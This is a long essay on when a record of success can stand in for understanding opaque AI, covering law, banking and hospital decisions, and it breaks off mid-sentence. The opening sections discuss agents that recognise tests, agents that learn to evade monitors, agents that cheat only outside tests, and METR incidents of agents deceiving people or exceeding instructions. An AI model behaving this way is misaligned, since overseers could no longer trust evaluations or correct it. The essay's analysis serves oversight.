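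In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, had an AUC of 0.83, while people scored 0.92. By 2026 researchers had also found signs that models recognized tests without saying so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in Claude Opus 4.6. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that agents know they are monitored and can learn during training to evade the monitors.

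A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose an agent recognises 80 percent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5 percent of all other runs, including ordinary use. Testers will see it cheat in 1 percent of runs, while users will see it cheat in 5 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the testers' estimate, but would make them more confident in it.

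Testers can make tests harder for an agent to tell apart from actual use by taking tasks from real work, or they can check a random sample of what the agent does in actual use. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, so even limited interpretability could make a test record more trustworthy. A weather model does not have this problem, because it calculates a forecast the same way whether or not anyone plans to score it.

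### Amodei's argument and the case for gradual deployment

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work. Developers cannot fully set limits on their models' behavior, and even a few mistakes in such work could be very harmful. He wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive, and he hoped it would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

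The 3/n rule supports this argument for the most dangerous uses. Showing that mistakes are rarer than one in a million would take three million realistic trials, and nobody can run that many when a single mistake could black out a country. But it does not follow that researchers can provide the understanding Amodei wants, and their present methods cannot provide it.

Many companies instead give agents more freedom gradually and monitor them. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices of up to 100 dollars while staff check every payment. After 3,000 correct payments, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will be wrong, so mistakes should cost it less than 10 cents per invoice on average. It might then let the agent pay larger invoices. Real invoices are better evidence than invented ones, and early mistakes are cheap because the invoices are small. However, larger invoices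 may attract cleverer fraud, so the firm would need to check payments closely again each time it raises the limit.

Some evidence supports monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived people. In 25 of them, agents did both. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, none of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the collection can include only incidents that people know about, so it would omit any in which an agent successfully hid its actions.

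When the tolerable failure rate is very low, a monitor also has to catch nearly every failure. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and a monitor catches 90 percent of those, about eight runs in 10,000 would contain undetected cheating. To reduce that to one in a million, the monitor could miss at most one case of cheating in 8,000. It would also have to act before the harm occurred, which is possible for an invoice awaiting payment but not for an email the agent has already sent.

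Gradual deployment is therefore a reasonable answer to Amodei when people can check and undo the agent's work. It is a poor answer when the first serious failure could be a disaster, because success at low stakes does not show what the agent would do at much higher stakes.

### When a record of success is enough

The four cases differ in ways that matter more than how opaque the systems are:

| | Weather forecasts | Climate projections | Sepsis alarms | Language-model agents |
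|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do people learn the result? | Within days | After decades | Within days, but treatment can obscure it | Quickly for some tasks, never for others |
| Do new cases resemble tested ones? | Usually, except for unprecedented events | No | Often, if the hospital tests on its own patients | Often unknown |
| Does the system behave the same in tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
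| Can people limit the harm from a mistake? | Often, by comparing several models | Only partly | Often, if doctors examine the patient too | It depends on what the agent may do |

A record of success is a fair substitute for understanding when people can check many results soon, the cases ahead resemble those already tested, the system cannot behave differently under test, and people can survive the mistakes that the record cannot rule out. Before buying a system, an organisation can estimate whether testing could be enough. It should decide how often it could tolerate a serious failure, divide three by that rate, and ask whether it could run that many realistic trials without hurting anyone. A shop predicting tomorrow's sales could easily do this, but the operator of a nuclear power station could not.

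When one of these features is missing, people may need to understand only the part of the system that the tests cannot cover. ECMWF could remove the false rain without knowing how AIFS predicts wind. A hospital with a new scanner needs to know whether its network depends on features of the old scanner, and it can often find out. An agent that can recognise tests is harder to deal with, because people do not know how it will behave when nobody is testing it, and that could affect every task it performs.

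## Laws that tie a system's role to its opacity

Courts and regulators had to decide what opaque systems may do before philosophers and testers agreed. They rarely restrict opacity directly. A rule may apply because a system changes its own rules, because a decision could do serious harm, or because nobody can give or check the reasons for a result. A neural network can fall under one of these rules but not another.

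### Barring a system from deciding alone

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that when an algorithm revises the rules it applies, officials cannot know which rules produced a decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld this part of the law, subject to several conditions:

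- The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, describe how it works in outline. If the agency cannot do so without revealing a legally protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
- People can appeal to the agency, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions.
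- The agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case.

Because of the duty to explain, the Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Suppose a town allocates nursery places by points, with 10 for a single parent and 5 for a child whose sister already attends. A fixed program could allocate the places alone, but one that changed the points every night could do so only if officials controlled and approved the changes.

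The express ban applies to algorithms that modify themselves, so it does not cover a network that the town trained once and then left unchanged. But with present methods, officials could not explain in detail how such a network had treated a particular family, so it would still fail the condition from which the Council derived the ban. The Council also stressed that the law covers only rules and criteria that the agency has defined in advance, and nobody at the agency defines what a network learns. The decision therefore makes more sense as a limit on opacity, with self-modifying algorithms as the clearest case.

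This approach lets agencies automate routine cases and guarantees that a person will hear any appeal. An agency can evade it by having an official approve every result, and the Affelnet case showed how little such an official might do. An agency could also have a manager approve each night's changes without studying them, because the Council did not specify how thorough the approval must be.

### Barring a use altogether

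The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case about passenger screening. Airlines send booking records, including itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each EU country. The unit's computers compare the records with criteria fixed in advance to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An EU directive already limited the system to an advisory role by requiring a person to review every match and forbidding authorities to act against anyone because of the computer's result alone.

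The court held that the requirement to fix criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review (paragraph 194 of the judgment). It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone (paragraph 195). The official reviewing the match would then have little basis for assessing it, and the passenger could not effectively argue in court that the program had discriminated against her.

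Human review matters here because, according to figures the court cited, reviewers found that at least five out of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. An official who knows that a program flagged a man for buying a one-way ticket in cash can find out that he was flying home to a funeral. She would not know what to check if she saw only his score of 0.9.

Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning the judgment excludes. On a narrow reading, paragraph 194 covers only systems that keep changing on their own during use, so a police unit could train a model on old records, stop the training, have officials approve the result and then start screening passengers. On a broad reading, the unit could not do this with a large network, because officials would still not know why the network had flagged anyone, and so the problems in paragraph 195 would remain after training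 stopped.

The narrow reading is closer to the court's wording, though the broad one fits its reasons better. A small, readable model that no longer changes should be acceptable under either reading. The judgment interprets a directive that already required fixed criteria, so it does not automatically apply to other uses of AI, such as tax inspections.

A ban on the use is harder to evade than the French rule, since adding a person does not make the use legal. But if an opaque network could halve the number of false matches, the ban would expose many innocent travellers to checks they could have avoided. The court left little room to weigh that benefit, because it treated access to an effective legal remedy as a right.

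### Requiring reasons for a refusal

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before neural networks were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

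The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Payment record | 28 | 30 | 2 |

In this invented case, her main reason is her short time in her job. The method works because the lender adds up separate points for each factor. A neural network doesn't produce separate points, so a lender that uses one has to estimate each factor's contribution, often with SHAP, which can be misleading for these networks.

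The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, concluded in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for refusals. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest item on its sample form when the real reason was something else. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

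Neither circular is still in effect. Both were among the 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the circular on sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The bureau had adopted a general policy of avoiding issuing guidance.

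The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender must still give its real reasons, and a court could still find that using an unexplainable model breaks the law. But the bureau no longer states this view in an official document, and a lender may reasonably suspect that the bureau is less likely to enforce it.

European data protection law covers similar cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data.

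The court held that giving her a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. She could not have used either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This suggestion makes the ruling easier to satisfy with an opaque system than it first appears, because a company can get such an answer by rerunning a network that nobody can read. The woman could then plan her next application, but she would not know why the network weighted income as it did, so she could not easily object that the weight was unreasonable. Whether such an explanation is enough will depend on how strictly courts interpret "principles actually applied".

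Under the same ruling, an agency that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no comparable right when he tried to find out how COMPAS had calculated his scores.

In both systems, a decision that matters to someone triggers the duty to explain, so a lender that uses a readable model has it too. The duty rules out an opaque model only if the lender cannot explain it. It puts the moral right to an explanation into practice, and it will allow more models as methods of explanation improve, without any change to the law. The easiest way to evade it is to give applicants plausible but false reasons. Applicants cannot detect this, but a regulator could take 200 refusals attributed to short employment, change only the length of employment in each file and rerun the model. If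 the scores hardly moved, the regulator would have reason to doubt the lender's explanation.

### Lighter regulation for advice that a doctor can review

American law gives makers of medical software a reward for making its advice reviewable. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. For other software, the maker may have to get clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

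1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It works on medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A network that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, no matter how well its results are explained. The fourth criterion concerns opacity, and the FDA explains how it interprets this criterion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). The software or its label should state in plain language what information the program uses, how its developers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and note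 any missing data. The FDA applies this to complex and proprietary software too.

One of its examples is a program that suggests what to do after a patient's yearly mammogram, having learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinics. It fails because the doctor cannot see which facts it considered, which of them most influenced the advice, or whether the clinics' patients resembled hers. Another example is a program that ranks treatments for depression. Its inputs are clear, but it fails because it neither supplies the full reports of the studies it relies on nor shows which of them best match the patient.

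The FDA also does not think a doctor can review advice properly when she has to act immediately, and it worries that urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not, and neither would a sepsis alarm.

None of this requires a doctor to understand how a network turns inputs into outputs. Most of the information the FDA recommends is evidence about whether the program is reliable, which a computational reliabilist would also want. The FDA adds that it helps if doctors can see how the program's logic applied to the patient. A maker might list the influential factors for this purpose, but if the program is a large network, the list could be wrong. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways, so it is unclear how opaque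 a program can be and still qualify.

The FDA loosened its rules in 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version had attracted criticism. The FDA still holds that a program should offer options rather than a single answer, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against a program that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The agency gives examples of such cases but no general test. The law firm bulletin in the National Law Review adds that the agency removed most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third criterion, and now considers urgency mainly under the fourth.

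Software that fails the criteria can still be sold and used if its maker meets the rules for devices, which for many products means showing a regulator that they are safe and effective. A maker can choose between doing this and making the software's advice reviewable. This is sensible, because a doctor who cannot check the advice has more need for others to have tested the software.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do. The software remains exempt even if a doctor with eight minutes for each patient accepts its advice without opening the studies behind it. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations hardly helped clinicians resist a biased model, suggests that even a doctor who checks the advice may miss a fault. The FDA recognises that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice.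 Requiring such tests for every exempt program would remove much of this weakness.

### Limiting how much a model's answer can count

Banks must fund part of their lending with money that can absorb losses, known as capital. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators publish a standard method for calculating the risk but let some banks use their own models instead. A bank profits from a model that makes its loans look safe, so an opaque model that underestimates risk could go unchallenged until the loans fail.

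Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises bank and insurance supervisors, look for a compromise between banning such models and trusting them. Supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the total below the standard method's answer. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, the floor is 72.5 percent once it is fully in force:

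risk used = the larger of (the model's figure) and (0.725 × the standard figure).

Suppose the standard method gives a bank 1,000 million euros of risk-weighted assets, meaning loans and other assets adjusted for risk. Its opaque model gives 600 million. If the bank needs capital worth 8 percent of the total, the results are:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets (million euros) | Capital needed (million euros) |
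|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1,000 | 80 |
| Opaque model with no floor | 600 | 48 |
| Opaque model with a 72.5% floor | 725 | 58 |
| Opaque model with an 85% floor | 850 | 68 |

The 85 percent floor is an invented example, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not propose a figure. With this floor, no error in the model could put the bank's capital more than 12 million euros below the standard amount. Nobody has to understand the model to know this. But the floor protects people only as well as the standard method does. If that method also underestimates the risk of the loans, both figures will be too low.

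Basel III applies the floor to the bank's total, so an opaque model can go below the floor on its own loans if the bank's other figures are high enough. Suppose a bank has two groups of loans, each rated at 500 million by the standard method. The opaque model rates one group at 300 million, and an ordinary model rates the other at 500 million. The total of 800 million is above the floor of 725 million, so the floor has no effect, even though the opaque model has cut its group's figure by 40 percent. A separate floor for the opaque model would raise that group to at least 362.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss a floor on the risk weights that such models produce, which would suit the problem better.

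A floor also weakens a bank's reason to improve its model, because once the model's figure is below the floor, making it more accurate may save the bank nothing. The drawback of limiting models to certain risks is that someone must choose which ones. Loans to millions of households might be a good choice, since defaults are common enough to test the model. Very large companies default so rarely that a clean record on their loans would be little evidence that the model is accurate.

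For uses other than calculating capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could exempt a model from the usual standards of explanation if it clearly outperforms simpler models and falls only a little short of those standards. The bank would have to test the model often and be ready to withdraw it quickly. They also suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one, a rule much like the weaker of the two laws Rudin proposed.

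Existing rules differ on what a bank should do about a model that it buys and cannot fully examine. The United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. American guidance lets a bank rely more on comparing the model with others and on changing the inputs to see what happens. The Emirati rule would exclude many products. In a British survey, half the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

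A 2025 paper by the international association of insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, includes a stricter option, under which insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Suppose a simple formula sets a driver's premium at 500 euros and a network estimates that it should be 700. The insurer's staff investigate, find that the formula ignores the extra danger of young people driving at night, and add a term for it. The premium still comes from a formula that staff can read and customers can question.

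The network's role here is exploratory, which keeps most of its reasoning out of the final decision. An insurer could evade the limit by adjusting the formula until it matched the network's outputs, without finding out why the two had differed. Supervisors could discourage this by asking for independent evidence for each new term, such as records of accidents at night.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

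The European Union's AI Act sets requirements based on the stakes of a system's use. Those for "high-risk" systems cover many used in hiring, education, credit and migration, as well as safety-related AI in certain regulated products. The requirements are the same for readable and opaque models used for the same task. The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so many exploratory uses are exempt.

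Three of its articles deal with opacity and human control. A law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed two of them:

| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The system is transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
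| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it | The same dates as Article 13 |
| 86 | People can get an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The official text on EUR-Lex applies the later dates to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to apply already, because the amended timetable, reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for everything it does not list separately.

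In practice, the right to an explanation under Article 86 may do little before December 2027. Another provision exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The exemption refers to the whole Act, not only to Articles 13 and 14, so a bank that uses an older scoring system could argue that it doesn't have to give anyone an explanation. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

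The exemption gives companies a way to avoid the rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a maker that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A company could therefore launch an opaque hiring system in November 2027 and stay exempt by leaving its design unchanged. It would also have a reason to avoid improvements that might count as a significant change, even if they made the system safer or easier to understand.

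Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output. It does not require anyone to read a network's reasoning, so an opaque network with thorough instructions could probably comply, although "transparent enough" is vague enough that regulators could disagree. Article 14 requires makers to design for oversight and to take account of automation bias, but a good design cannot guarantee that a tired official will notice a mistake.

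Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or rights. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces this wording, which includes decisions in which the system only advised. This goes beyond the SCHUFA ruling, which covers a score only if the lender draws strongly on it. But the listed systems do not include most medical devices, so a patient generally could not use Article 86 to ask why a network had scored her X-ray as clear.

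Article 86 is vague about what an explanation must contain. A bank might tell a woman that the system rated her as high-risk and that an employee refused her loan for that reason. This would describe the system's role but not help her contest the rating. Austria's social ministry has published a 60-page legal opinion solely on the duty to explain, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. Courts have yet to settle how much detail people can demand.

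### Which rules are hardest to evade

An organisation that wants to keep using an opaque network might stop it from learning, or put a person in charge of approving its results. The rules differ in how they respond:

| Rule | Does it still apply if the network stops learning before use? | Does it still apply if a person approves each result? |
|---|---|---|
| French limit on deciding alone | Probably, because of the duty to explain | No, if the person really takes part |
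| EU ban in passenger screening | Disputed | Yes |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Yes | Yes |
| EU data protection right to an explanation | Yes | Only if the person draws strongly on the network's output |
| FDA test of whether a doctor can review the advice | Yes | Yes |
| Output floor for banks | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 86 | Yes, once they cover the system | Yes |

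Self-modification alone is a poor trigger for legal restrictions. There is good reason to control it, because inspectors can easily check for it and a system that changes every night can invalidate the previous day's tests. But most of the opacity in a large network remains after training stops. A legislature worried about unexplained decisions should address them explicitly instead of relying on a ban on self-learning.

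Duties to give reasons come closer to the real concern and become less restrictive as explanations improve, but they work only if somebody checks that the reasons are true. To check this, regulators need access to the model and staff who know how to test it. Without them, the duty may favour a lender that invents convincing reasons over one that admits it cannot find any.

An output floor is the hardest of these rules to evade with a misleading explanation, because it doesn't depend on explanations. It requires a trusted second method and a numerical result. A bank supervisor has both, but a judge has no standard formula for how long someone should spend in prison, so a court cannot use a floor to make a secret or unreadable score safe.

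## Choosing which transparency to pay for

A hospital can comply with every applicable law and still not know whether a system is safe for its own patients. It then has to decide which checks to buy. Suppose a hospital buys an alarm from a software vendor. Every hour, the alarm uses each patient's records to estimate the chance that she will become dangerously ill within a day, and it alerts a nurse if the chance is high. The hospital has $250,000 to spend on making the alarm safer to use. This case and all its figures are hypothetical.

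Once the hospital has matched each source of opacity to a remedy, it can estimate whether the remedy is worth its price:

net value = p × r × L − c

Here p is the chance that this kind of opacity hides a serious fault, r is the chance that the remedy reveals the fault in time, L is the loss the fault would cause, and c is the remedy's cost. L includes harm to patients, so someone has to put a price on that harm.

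The hospital considers four options:

- **Training-data records** describe the patients from whom the alarm learned. They might show that few were over 80, although many of the hospital's own patients are.
- **A code and integration audit** checks how the hospital's data reach the alarm and what the program does with them. An engineer might find that a blood test arrives in the wrong units.
- **Explanations of the learned rule** estimate what the alarm responds to. They might show that it reacts mainly to tests that doctors order when they are already worried.
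- **A silent trial** runs the alarm on current patients without showing staff the output, so that the hospital can compare its warnings with what happened. This is testing, not transparency, because it can show that the alarm fails without showing why.

| Option | p | r | L | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | 0.30 | 0.60 | $2.0 million | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Code and integration audit | 0.10 | 0.80 | $1.5 million | $80,000 | $40,000 |
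| Explanations of the learned rule | 0.20 | 0.15 | $2.0 million | $150,000 | −$90,000 |
| Silent trial | 0.20 | 0.70 | $2.0 million | $100,000 | $180,000 |

For the records, 0.30 × 0.60 × $2.0 million is $360,000, and subtracting their $60,000 cost leaves $300,000. The hospital should buy the records, the audit and the silent trial, which together cost $240,000.

Nobody knows p or r exactly, so the hospital should check how far off its estimates could be before its choice would change. The records are worth buying as long as the chance of a fault in the training data is above 5 percent, and the estimate is 30 percent. The audit is worth buying only if the relevant chance is above about 7 percent, and the estimate is 10 percent, so the case for it is much weaker.

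### Evidence behind the estimates

Training-data records come first in this example partly because people cannot get the same information by reading the rule or the code. Creel describes a program that predicts reoffending from past arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the program learns from biased figures, and people can see the problem only if they know how the police collected them.

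Integration faults are also common enough to take seriously. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory test results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower on live patients than on old records, possibly because some data in the hospital's archive were not available to the live system, or because the live data did not exactly match the training data. A vendor could not discover such faults at its own office, because they arise when someone connects the model to a particular hospital.

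*The silent trial* reports a larger failure. A model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an AUC of 0.90 in development but only 0.50 when researchers ran it silently on new patients. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. Testing revealed the failure, but the researchers had to compare the new data with the old to find its causes. Without records of the training data, a hospital running the same trial might have learned only that it should switch the model off.

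The estimate for explanations is low because present methods are weak. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

Explanations can still help people interpret a failure that testing has found. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test, its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. SHAP had ranked the recorded reason for the appointment as the most important factor, so the researchers paid particular attention when the share of appointments with no recorded reason fell from about 14 percent to about 5 percent. This change may partly explain the decline, though they did not prove it.

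### When explanations would be worth buying

The explanations cost $150,000 and could prevent an expected loss of 0.20 × $2.0 million, or $400,000, if they always revealed the fault. They therefore break even when

r = 150,000 / 400,000 = 0.375.

If better methods raised r above 0.375, the hospital would have good reason to ask for a larger budget. It would need another $140,000 to buy all four options. With only $250,000, it could buy explanations and records by giving up both the audit and the trial, but this would be worthwhile only if r were above 0.925.

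If the price of explanations fell to $90,000, the hospital could buy them by giving up only the audit, and the swap would be worthwhile once r exceeded 0.325. The hospital should therefore repeat the calculation when methods improve rather than treat its first answer as permanent.

### Two checks may find the same fault

Adding up the net values of the three chosen options gives $520,000, but this is too high if they overlap. Suppose every fault that the silent trial could find is also one that the training-data records could reveal. If the hospital buys the records first, they miss 40 percent of these faults, so the chance that one remains for the trial to find falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The trial is then worth

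0.08 × 0.7 × $2.0 million − $100,000 = $12,000,

instead of $180,000. This assumes that the trial is just as good at finding the faults that the records missed.

The trial is barely worth its cost in that extreme case. The real overlap is probably smaller, since the vendor's records cannot reveal a wrong unit in the hospital's own data. The hospital can reduce the uncertainty by buying the records and revising its estimates before it pays for anything else. If the records show that the alarm was trained only on children's data, the hospital can cancel the purchase and save the cost of the trial.

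### What checks and records cost in practice

Only a few costs have been published. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited two models at Stanford that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. The work took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), American health officials valued a software developer's time at $139 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, the audit cost about $16,000, though doctors' time would cost more. The delay may matter more to a hospital than the labour. Clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as obstacles, and a larger budget for explanations would not remove either.

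The Stanford audit also shows why a hospital should not pay for readability alone. One model added up 46 weighted factors, while the other combined many decision trees and used 13,189 factors. Among general hospital patients who doctors thought might well die within a year, the simpler model flagged 20 percent and the complex one 69 percent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simpler model used a stricter cut-off and some doctors could have seen the complex model's flags. Even so, the hospital could not have learned from the 46 factors how many patients the simpler model missed.

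Records of training data take more work to produce. The same officials had estimated that a vendor would need 2,200 to 4,600 hours to meet a federal requirement on decision-support software, which included producing such records. That is roughly $306,000 to $639,000 at $139 an hour. They estimated that updating the records could take up to 1,085 more hours a year, or about $151,000. A vendor can spread these costs over all its customers.

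HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the requirement covered, including who developed and funded a system, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Vendors had to provide this information in plain language, but a new rule removes the requirement from 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, since many things that certification used to guarantee will now depend on what buyers negotiate. The hospital in the example should therefore demand the records before it signs, while it can still refuse to buy.

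The hospital has $10,000 left after buying its three checks. It could use this to test whether nurses notice and understand the alarm. Federal officials estimate that designing such a test, recruiting at least ten users and reporting the results costs $8,000 to $12,000 a year for each function tested.

### Choosing the alarm's role

Suppose all three checks find nothing wrong. The chance of a hidden fault is then lower, but it isn't zero. For a remedy that finds no fault, the remaining chance is

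p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

For the training data, this is 0.12 / 0.82, so the chance of a fault falls from 30 to about 15 percent. The chance of an integration fault falls from 10 to about 2 percent, and the chance of the kind of fault the silent trial tests for falls from 20 to about 7 percent. The hospital bought no explanations, so the chance of a fault in the learned rule may still be close to 20 percent, unless the silent trial would have exposed some of those faults too.

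The hospital should therefore choose a role for the alarm in which someone is likely to catch a mistake in the learned rule. It can use the alarm as advice to nurses, who continue their normal rounds. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and nurses may still notice a patient the alarm missed. The hospital could also let the alarm schedule an extra blood-pressure reading automatically, because an unnecessary reading does little harm.

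The greater danger is that nurses will visit patients less often when the alarm is silent. Nobody assesses a patient who gets no visit, so the alarm would in effect determine which patients are assessed, though nobody approved it for that use. The hospital should not let staff skip checks because of a low score until it has evidence that doing so is safe.

The silent trial can supply some of that evidence, since nurses make their usual rounds throughout. If 3,000 patients with low scores passed through the wards and none deteriorated, the hospital could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such patients would. It might then reduce night-time checks for low-scoring patients on one ward and watch the results. Reliable explanations of the learned rule would also justify a wider role for the alarm, particularly if they showed that it relied on signs of illness and not on doctors'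 orders.

A trial has to run long enough to include the cases that matter. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If two in 100 patients deteriorate and the hospital admits 50 patients a day, it will take 100 days to observe about 100 cases.

Evidence that a system's performance has declined should narrow its role. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm that prompted doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that it failed hundreds of times to prompt this discussion for patients who needed it. A hospital that tested the algorithm only before introducing it would miss such a decline.

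*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that experts widely recommend monitoring but often leave unclear what result should trigger action and who is responsible. The hospital can settle both in advance. For example, its chief nurse might switch the alarm back to silent running if it catches fewer than 60 percent of deteriorating patients in any month, or if staff add more errors than they remove by overruling it. A new laboratory supplier or a software update should trigger another silent trial. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest automatic "circuit breakers" for banks' models, and a hospital could use one to stop the alarm if, for instance, a whole ward's scores suddenly dropped to zero.

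### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives weight to an explanation only if it helps prevent a loss. That is reasonable for an alarm that brings a nurse to the bedside, since few patients would demand reasons for an extra visit. But suppose the hospital also used the score to decide who got its last intensive-care bed. A patient who was denied the bed could be owed reasons even if providing them cost more than it saved. If the hospital can't afford to provide adequate reasons, or nobody can produce them, it should allocate the bed by another method.

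Patients may also want to know that the alarm exists. Researchers who tested the kidney model found that patients did not know enough about how it would be used in their care, and designed its display partly to address this. A hospital can easily give patients this information without access to the learned rule, whatever it decides about explanations.

The formula also omits faults that nobody thought to list. The hospital can estimate p for wrong units because engineers have seen that mistake before, but it cannot estimate p for a fault it has never imagined. Nobody had assigned a probability to the asthma fault in the pneumonia data before a readable model exposed it. The formula may therefore undervalue open-ended methods, including explanations and silent trials, compared with an audit that works through a checklist. A hospital could allow for this by keeping some money in reserve and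 asking its auditors to spend part of their time looking for anything strange.

### Who should pay for shared research

The calculation for one hospital also ignores the benefit to others. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same alarm, and the $150,000 study of its learned rule would help each of them as much as the first. Each hospital's expected benefit is $60,000, so the study is worth

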